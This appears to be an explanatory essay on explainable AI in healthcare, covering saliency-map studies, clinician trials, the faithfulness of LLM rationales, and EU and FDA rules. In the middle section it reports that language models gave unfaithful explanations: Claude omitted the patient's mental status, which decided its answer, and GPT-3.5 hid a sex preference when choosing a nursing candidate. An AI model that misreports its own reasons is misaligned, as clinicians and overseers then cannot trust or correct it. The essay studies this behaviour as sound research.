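Radiologists expect more explanation from one another than a heat map provides. *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning* (2023) describes how one person persuades another of a reading by pointing to a region and then to particular features within it. A heat map marks only the region. When the finding is negative, there may be no region to mark, and a writer on The Health Care Blog asks what it would mean to highlight the most important area of an X-ray that shows no fracture.

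Cinà and colleagues reply that this criticism applies mainly to images, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own, while an entry in a patient's record does. If an explanation singles out body mass index and blood glucose, a clinician can judge whether those are sensible grounds for the estimate. This is a fair reply, but the explanation still describes only the model. If high glucose raised the estimated risk, lowering the patient's glucose would not necessarily lower the real risk, and Cinà and colleagues themselves warn against reading explanations as evidence about treatments.

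*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) argues that post-hoc methods such as surrogate models give clinicians "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the system works. The reasons these methods produce are not necessarily the reasons behind the prediction, so a clinician could be misled however carefully they read the explanation. The paper adds that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that people tend to turn simple reasons into a story and become overconfident.

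They make an exception for researchers, who may use several rough explanations to generate hypotheses and then test them. A clinician deciding on a treatment often has no time to run such tests.

### Maps compared with radiologists' outlines

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight kinds of saliency map on two public collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and the other with boxes around signs of pneumonia. They treated each map as a guess about which pixels belonged to the abnormality. Their score, which is 1 for a perfect map, combines precision, the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the annotated area, and recall, the share of that area that the map highlights.

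They also scored a fixed map, made by averaging the outlines from other patients. This map is the same for every patient, whatever their X-ray shows.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Fixed average map | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, was the only method that did significantly better than the fixed map.

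This test measures plausibility, because it compares the maps with radiologists' markings. In another test, more relevant to faithfulness, Arun and colleagues replaced the model's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. A random network has learned nothing about lungs, so its maps should look quite different from the originals. Five of the eight methods failed this test on the pneumothorax images, and two failed on the pneumonia images. XRAI failed on both, although its maps had matched the radiologists' markings best. Its maps probably looked right partly because of the shapes in the X-ray itself.

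The researchers then trained the same network design twice and compared the two versions' maps. For pneumothorax, similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, where 1 means identical. Two networks trained to draw outlines scored 0.98. A hospital that installed a retrained version of its model might therefore see a different explanation of the same X-ray, even if the diagnosis stayed the same.

Saporta and colleagues compared saliency maps with radiologists' judgement on ten findings, including enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that the maps were consistently worse than the radiologists at locating abnormalities. Some clinics were already using such maps for quality assurance.

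### Whether the maps help clinicians

In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), saliency maps barely helped radiologists diagnose pneumothorax. The radiologists read X-rays with a model's prediction, then read them again with a saliency map added. They detected pneumothorax in 64% of the readings where it was present before seeing the map and 65% afterwards, and correctly cleared 84% of healthy cases both times.

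The model was wrong in many of these cases, and radiologists resisted its mistakes about as often with the maps as without them. In the published counts for those cases, they were right in 119 of 210 readings without the map and in 121 with it.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a similar result for brain scans. Thirty-five neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant. In another study in the review, 97 clinicians gave heat maps high ratings for trust and clarity, but such ratings do not measure whether diagnoses improved.

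*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each of three causes was. Two cases came without AI, to establish a baseline. Six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps explaining the predictions.

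| | Change from baseline accuracy (73.0%), prediction only | Change with a heat map added |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the loss of accuracy caused by the biased model by about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study found no clear benefit, but it cannot rule out a modest one. The Hospitalist reports that the loss of accuracy came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have.

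Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased model's heat maps focused entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, and that the researchers had expected participants to notice and disregard the predictions. This differs from the failure Ghassemi and her co-authors described, in which the map falls on a plausible place. Here the maps gave clinicians a usable warning, but they mostly did not act on it, possibly because few of them had practice reading heat maps. The study was also a web survey, and people may take more care with real patients.

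Scepticism towards AI is not a reliable protection either. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes research that Ghassemi presented in 2020, in which medical experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them as much as advice they believed came from a person. Ghassemi also cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see a model's formula. The formula was a completely faithful explanation of the model, so faithfulness alone does not keep people alert.

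### From coloured regions to written reasons

These findings apply only partly to language models. A written rationale such as "the cloudy area in the lower left lung suggests infection" states what the model supposedly concluded, which a heat map leaves the radiologist to infer. But the model now supplies the favourable interpretation that the radiologist once had to add. If the model actually responded to the tube, the sentence is more misleading than the coloured patch, because it gives a reason that played no part in the answer. The charge of ersatz understanding therefore applies at least as strongly to an explanation that the model writes after its answer.

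The experiments on clinicians are harder to apply to language models. Deference to a machine is a human tendency, so it probably does not depend on whether the machine produces a picture or a paragraph. The size of the effect may well differ, since a written argument could be both more persuasive than a heat map and easier to refute.

### Medical reasons that leave out what mattered

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measured how faithful language models' explanations are on questions from medical licensing exams. It used 30 questions that describe a patient and ask about diagnosis or treatment. For each question, GPT-4o listed the pieces of information in the description, such as the vital signs, and wrote versions of the question with one piece removed. The model being tested then answered each version 50 times.

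The causal effect of a piece of information C is the difference between the model's answers with and without it:

CE = Σ p′(y) log [ p′(y) / p(y) ]

where p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, p′(y) is its probability after the removal of C, and the sum runs over all the answer options. If removing C lowers the probability of one answer from 90% to 77% and raises that of another from 10% to 23%, the effect is about 0.07 with natural logarithms. If the first answer falls to 60% and the second rises to 40%, the effect is about 0.31.

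The researchers also measured how often the model's explanations implied that C had influenced the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two measures across all the pieces of information in a question. It is 1 if the explanations mention each piece in proportion to its effect, and negative if they tend to mention the pieces that mattered less more often.

| Model | Faithfulness | 90% credible interval |
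|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the models means little. But all three scores are well below 1, and the explanations of the stronger models were not clearly better.

One question describes a 19-year-old woman with anorexia who collapsed at cheerleading practice, and asks for the best long-term treatment. On arrival at hospital she is alert and oriented, and she later refuses fluids and meals. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

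| Information about the patient | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

Mental status affected Claude's answer more than anything else in the description, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. Claude may have been right to use it, since the options included both in-patient psychiatric care and cognitive behavioural therapy. Even so, the explanations were unfaithful. A doctor who read one would not learn that the answer depended on mental status, and so would have no reason to check it again if the patient became confused.

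The patient's age and sex had little effect on the GPT models' answers to the medical questions, and the models' explanations seldom cited either. Outside medicine, the explanations were less faithful. When Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job, it chose the woman 74% of the time. After they swapped the candidates' sexes, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age and skills but never sex.

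The study used only thirty questions, and its method can fail if two pieces of information are related. For example, removing the diagnosis of anorexia may change little if the refused meals still suggest it. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. In Mayne and colleagues' 2026 tests, explanations from newer models did help observers predict answers about heart disease and diabetes, but such explanations can still omit a fact that was decisive for a particular patient.

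### Measuring reliance on an assistant

An AI assistant can raise doctors' average accuracy and still lead them into errors they would not have made alone, so experiments on clinicians have to measure both. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians spoke with simulated patients played by GPT-4o, on cases chosen to be difficult, and in some cases an AI assistant suggested diagnoses during the conversation. Separately from accuracy, the researchers recorded how often a physician submitted a wrong diagnosis that matched a wrong suggestion shown by the assistant. They expected the assistant to increase both accuracy and this kind of error.

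The design compares physicians with an assistant to physicians without one, so it can measure the effect of the whole assistant but not the separate effect of the reasons it gives. Measuring the effect of the reasons would require a third group who see the suggestions without them, as in Jabbour's experiment.

Even this would leave open whether clinicians use the content of an explanation or are merely reassured that there is one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) tested this, though not with a language model. The system recommends an insulin dose and lists how much each fact about the patient contributed. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled these contributions among the facts, and experts checked that none of the results was medically plausible. Clinicians chose a dose first without help, then after seeing the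 recommended dose, and finally after also seeing the false reasons, without being told they were false.

If clinicians are less confident when given false reasons than true ones, they are reading the explanation; if they are equally confident, its content isn't affecting their confidence. The same test would be easy to run on a language model by pairing its answer with a rationale written for a different answer or patient.

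### Too much trust and too little

Clinicians can err by trusting an unsound explanation or by distrusting a sound one. Most of the evidence so far concerns the first error, but the second also harms patients if it leads a doctor to reject a correct diagnosis.

A simple calculation shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose a model is right for 80 of 100 patients and a clinician working alone is right for 70%, whether or not the model is right. The clinician accepts the model's answer if its explanation is convincing and otherwise decides alone. Let a be the share of the model's right answers that come with a convincing explanation, and b the share of its wrong answers that do. The expected number of correct diagnoses is

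80a + 0.7 × (100 − 80a − 20b) = 70 + 24a − 14b

| What the clinician does | a | b | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Always accepts its answer | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| Finds nearly every explanation convincing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 79 |
| Finds mainly those for right answers convincing | 0.9 | 0.3 | 87 |
| Finds few explanations convincing | 0.3 | 0.1 | 76 |

Explanations that are equally convincing for right and wrong answers are slightly worse than none, because the clinician occasionally rejects the model's answer for no good reason. In the last two rows, an explanation is three times as likely to convince when the answer is right, but the suspicious clinician still does worse than one who accepts every answer.

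In Jabbour's experiment, b seems to have been too high, since the clinicians often followed the biased model despite its odd heat maps. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) illustrates how a could become too low. On a measure of overlap, the maps scored between 0.05 and 0.41 against seven radiologists, who scored between 0.47 and 0.97 against reference outlines. The radiologists complained that the maps were too broad and generic. Five of them said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned toward distrust. They were right about the maps, but a poor map is weak evidence about whether the model's diagnoses were accurate.

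Undue distrust does more harm as models improve. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's 2025 model o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. Suppose the model in the example were right for 95 patients and the clinician were still right for 70. Even the good explanations in the fourth row would then lead to 94.6 correct diagnoses, fewer than the 95 from always accepting the model's answer.

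The calculation shows that explanations have to be very good at separating right answers from wrong ones before they improve on a strong model. Clinicians will also find it harder to tell the two apart when the model is strong because, as Ghassemi has pointed out, people tend to over-trust a machine when they believe it can do something they cannot. Clinicians still have reason to check, since the calculation counts every error equally, and a wrong answer that kills a patient is worse than several that delay a recovery. It also assumes that the clinician's errors are unrelated to the model's.

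### Finding shortcuts before patients are at risk

Explanations have a better record when developers use them to look for faults across many cases. DeGrave and colleagues used explanation methods on models trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and found that the models relied on shortcuts, which are features that accompany a disease in the training data without being signs of it. CLP Magazine gives the example of a model that might infer COVID-19 from signs of old age because the disease is more common in older patients. DeGrave warned that such a model often works only in the hospital where it was developed. Zech's *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* had raised a similar concern about a network trained to detect pneumonia.

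A rough explanation can be enough for developers because they can check what it points to, as with the newsgroup classifier that relied on words from post headers. If many maps highlight the corner of the image where the hospital prints a label, a developer can cover that corner and run the model again. If the label turns out not to matter, the developer has lost only some time. The clinician sees one map, usually cannot run such experiments, and has to act on the model's answer.

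A saliency map that highlights a text label on a chest X-ray is good evidence that the model is faulty, but one that highlights the lung is only weak evidence that the model is working properly. Saliency maps can therefore help developers find faults, but they do not help clinicians confirm that a diagnosis is correct.

Cinà and colleagues see a role for clinicians as well. Developers could use explanations to discard an implausible model before a clinical trial, and later a doctor who notices an odd reason could report it, which might reveal a fault that affects many patients. They compare misread explanations to p-values, which researchers still use despite often misunderstanding them, and recommend training users. Jabbour's results make it doubtful that untrained clinicians would notice enough odd reasons for such reporting to work. Whether training would fix this is unknown but would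 be easy to test.

### Reasons a clinician can check

A written rationale can be useful even if it is not faithful. Suppose a language model writes that a heart attack is unlikely because two tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, were normal and the chest pain gets worse when the doctor presses on the ribs. The clinician can look up both tests, check whether the samples came late enough after the pain began, and press on the patient's ribs. If the facts are true and the argument is medically sound, the rationale supports the conclusion, however the model reached it. Doctors judge a colleague's reasoning in much the same way, without knowing what happened in the colleague's brain.

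Checking a model's stated reasons can catch an invented test result, a value from the wrong patient or a conclusion that does not follow. A heat map cannot be checked this way because it makes no statement that could be true or false. This is a strong argument for having language models give their reasons, and the objections of Ghassemi and Babic do not weaken this argument.

Checking a model's rationale is enough for only some uses. A doctor who checked Claude's explanation for the patient with anorexia would find the vital signs and the refusal of treatment in the notes, but would still not know that the answer depended most on the patient's mental status. A sound rationale is a reason to accept a conclusion, but it is poor evidence that the model treats men and women alike or that it would give the same answer for a slightly different patient. Checking also requires a clinician who knows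 enough to judge the argument and has time to look for facts the rationale leaves out.

Babic and colleagues recommend letting users request a model's output for variations of the input, which could show whether an omitted fact mattered. Trying a variation once is not enough, because a language model's answer can change by chance. Matton and colleagues used 50 responses for each version of a question. Software can easily collect that many, but a doctor on a ward round cannot.

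## What the law requires and what can stand in for an explanation

A doctor who doubts an AI's reasons can examine the patient again, but someone refused credit by a computer usually has only the reasons the company offers. European law therefore gives people in that position a right to an explanation. American rules on medical software instead use explanations to decide which programs the regulator needs to oversee.

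### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor. When she asked how it had reached this result, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting" and told her a score. According to the Vienna court that heard the dispute, that score indicated very good credit. The explanation therefore seems to have described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

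Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision that a computer made alone and that significantly affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a way that the person can understand, even if the calculation is complex. Neither a formula nor a description of every step is enough. In a credit-scoring case like this one, it may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

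This is a right to a local explanation, and an unfaithful one does not satisfy it. Rudin had complained that the GDPR left unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate or faithful to the model, and the words "actually applied" largely settle that. Most people will still struggle to tell whether an explanation is faithful, because they will have only a plausible story and not the two contradictory results that CK had. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK would need the formula, her own value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The EU court did not give her an automatic right to all of this. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. Someone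 can therefore check the explanation against the real procedure, but only once there is a dispute.

Even a true statement about how different data would have changed the result can leave out a lot. Suppose an agency approves anyone who earns at least €2,000 a month, and also anyone who has lived at the same address for three years and never missed a payment. It refuses an applicant who earns €1,800, has never missed a payment and moved house a year ago. Either an income of €2,000 or two more years at the same address would have changed the result. If the agency mentions only the income, the applicant will not learn that moving house counted against them.

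Explanations of this kind still suit language models better than most other kinds do, because the company can test them by changing the application and rerunning the model, without knowing how the model works inside.

The GDPR right to an explanation does not normally cover a decision that a doctor makes after considering an AI's suggestion. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital whose doctors accept nearly everything an AI proposes.

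### The AI Act's later deadlines

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, adds two provisions. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. In practice, providers do this mostly by documenting the whole system, including its purpose, accuracy, known limitations and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. They must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", which seems to allow systems that have no such ability. The documentation is global in scope, but it mainly covers how well the system works, with much less on how it reaches its outputs.

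Article 86 concerns local explanation. If an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, a person who believes the decision significantly harms their health, safety or rights can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes with a computer's help. But a bank could apparently comply by saying that its program rated the applicant as high risk and that the loan officer refused the application because of this rating and a low income. Both statements may be true even if nobody knows why the program gave that rating. A court might read the GDPR's "actually applied" standard into Article 86, although the wording does not clearly require it, and an invented reason would then not comply.

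The EU has postponed many of these requirements through an amending law, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates to 24 July 2026. The obligations in the part of the Act that includes Article 13 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

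Article 86 was not postponed, and it took effect on 2 August 2026 as originally scheduled. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them was postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet.

Patients may gain little from Article 86 in any case, because it applies only to the listed high-risk uses. The list includes emergency triage, but diagnostic software is usually high-risk because it counts as a medical device, rather than because its use is listed. A patient who receives a wrong diagnosis from a doctor using such software will generally have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

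### Which medical software the FDA oversees

In the United States, a good enough explanation can help exempt software from regulation as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, a program that advises clinicians is not a device if it meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets them. The program must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information such as the patient's notes, and it must support the clinician's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the program. Software that fails any of these criteria is still legal, but the FDA regulates it as a device and can require clearance or approval before sale.

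The FDA recommends that developers meet the last criterion by explaining the program both globally and locally. Clinicians should get a plain description of how the developers built and tested the algorithm and on what data, and should see which facts about the patient were relevant and which were missing. One of the agency's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The FDA would treat it as a device because the clinician cannot tell which information it took from the patient's record, whether its test data were independent of its training data, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

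An explanation that omits the most influential variable would seem to fail for the same reason. But the FDA does not describe a test of faithfulness in its nonbinding guidance. It suggests that some developers may need usability testing, which can show that clinicians understand an explanation but not that the explanation accurately describes how the model reached its output. Claude's rationale for the patient with anorexia, which never mentioned her mental status, could easily pass such a test.

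The agency's positive examples mostly avoid this problem. They include programs that match a patient to a practice guideline or search a database of clinical studies, so the basis they show the clinician is the one they used. A language model can cite the right guideline without having used it. Arguably, this does not matter legally, because the clinician can still check the model's argument and make the decision.

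The FDA does not think explanations help much in an emergency. A clinician who has to act immediately has too little time to review the reasons, and people over-rely on automated suggestions more when they are in a hurry. The FDA's list of devices includes software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm, so the hospital alarm for fever, low blood pressure and a positive culture would probably be a device even though anyone can understand its rule. The agency does not intend to regulate a program that estimates the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted the risk over the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has still not said when a decision becomes "time critical".

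The FDA classifies software that analyzes X-rays as a medical device, no matter how good its heat maps are, and does the same for software that advises patients directly. In both cases, the FDA does not treat a clinician's ability to review the software's reasons as a substitute for its own oversight.

### Readable models for part of the job

Rudin would prefer to avoid the need for separate explanations. She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would require companies to report how accurate a readable model is at the same task, so that buyers could see what they gain from the opaque one.

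These proposals are practical for a task like the FDA's heart-risk example, which has only a few measured inputs. A points score may do as well as a neural network, and if it doesn't, the size of the gap is worth knowing. But a rule that applies only where an equally good readable model exists would exempt nearly all chatbots, because no readable model matches the leading language models at open-ended text.

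Part of the process can still be readable. Suppose a patient's notes contain "denies chest pain, nausea or breathlessness". A language model could fill in a form with "no" for each of the three symptoms, and a points score could then calculate the risk from the form. The language model would still be a black box, but the clinician could compare every entry with the notes and work out the score by hand. This only works for information that has a place on the form. If a nurse has written that the patient "looks grey" and the form has no box for that, the score will leave it out, whereas a language model that estimated the risk directly might take it into account.

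### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that whether a medical system works matters more than whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before researchers understood its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. These treatments are justified by evidence that patients do better on them. London also pointed out that medical theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong, so insisting on an explanation can make care worse if it means choosing a less accurate system. He recommended limiting each AI system to specific tasks for which there is empirical evidence that it is accurate and reliable.

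This is a strong argument for a hospital or regulator deciding whether to use a system at all, especially given how little explanations have helped clinicians notice errors. One objection is that a test covers only the kinds of cases in it. Rare harms also take a great many cases to rule out. If a harm affects a share r of patients, the chance of seeing it at least once among n patients is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

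To have a 95% chance of seeing a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 patients.

Drugs have the same problem, but a drug stays the same for decades while evidence about it accumulates. A developer may replace a language model after a few months, and evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. Rerunning the old test questions on the new model takes an afternoon and costs far less than repeating a drug trial, but it only checks the cases someone thought to include the first time. London's restriction to specific tasks helps more, because a program that only treats acne meets a narrower range of patients than a chatbot that answers any medical question.

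Validation also cannot replace an explanation for the person affected by a decision. If a credit model is right 95% of the time, someone it has refused still does not know whether their refusal was one of the errors, or what they could say to contest it. CK needed to know about one result, and an accuracy figure only describes the model's performance on a group.

### Prescribing in stages

A pilot in Utah shows how physicians' review can build trust in an AI without an explanation of how it works. In October 2026, Nolla Health launched an app that can issue first prescriptions for acne to adults in the state. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), the patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and within 10 to 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. Physicians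 review the app's output less as the pilot goes on.

| Stage | Patients | Review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation | |

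To move to the next stage, the company has to get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

This design is good at finding common errors, as the formula for rare harms shows.

| Share of patients affected by an error | Chance that it occurs at least once in 100 patients | In 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | almost 100% |
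| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

A serious reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 would therefore probably not occur among the first 500 patients, and the app could reach the third stage with a perfect safety record.

The agreement target also has gaps. It allows five disagreements in 100 cases, and these may not be spread evenly. If 4% of patients have a different skin condition that looks like acne, the app could be wrong about every one of them and still reach 96%. An app could also meet the target by chance. If physicians would agree with it only 93% of the time in the long run, it would still have a 29% chance of reaching 95% in its first 100 cases.

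Agreement may be high partly because the physicians are reviewing a prescription that the AI has already written. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment often followed a model that was wrong. A more informative test would have some physicians choose a treatment before they see the app's choice. Reviewers may also depend on the information the app has collected. If it never asks about a medicine the patient is taking, a physician who reads only the app's record has no reason to object to the prescription.

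Whether an AI meets a target for agreement with physicians can depend on how agreement is measured, as an earlier Utah pilot shows. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* explains that the state let an AI from Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, with physicians checking the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months. A second physician reviewed the cases the first did not approve, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. Only the second figure would meet a 95% target like Nolla's. The sample was small, and the data came from the reviewing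 physicians.

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about that pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

In Nolla's third stage, most prescriptions go unchecked. Suppose the app treats 1,000 patients a month and an update makes it choose the wrong treatment for ten of them. If none of the ten reports a problem, a 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. The physician would then have to recognise the error, and would have little reason to suspect the update. Side effects trigger a review, but a patient whose cream doesn't work may stop using the app.

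The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and requires the company to get signed approval to change the methods and safety protocols in its proposal. Whether a new version of the model counts as such a change would depend on what the proposal says about updates. The agreement also bars the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. Liability gives the company a reason to prevent errors even if nobody can explain them, although a patient who sues may still have to show what went wrong. The state says the agreement is not an endorsement, and federal law still applies. Under the FDA's guidance, software that analyses face scans and prescribes directly to patients would seem to be a medical device.

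Acne is an unusually easy test for staged review because the condition is visible, mistakes are mostly mild, and the patient can tell within weeks or months whether the treatment is working. A missed cancer may not be discovered for years, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model several times. Reviewers of a diagnostic system could still compare its answers with physicians' answers, but they would learn too late about errors that both had made.

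### Monitoring every case from the inside

Physicians can review only a sample of cases, but software could check a model's activations every time the model runs. Banks have begun to explore this. In the podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two quantitative analysts at Barclays discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation.

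One general way to do this is with a probe. For example, a bank could train one to recognise when a model's activations represent an applicant's sex, and have a person check whether the model used that information. The probe covers every case, including the 90% that a monthly sample would skip, but a physician who reads a sample may notice a mistake that nobody had thought to look for.
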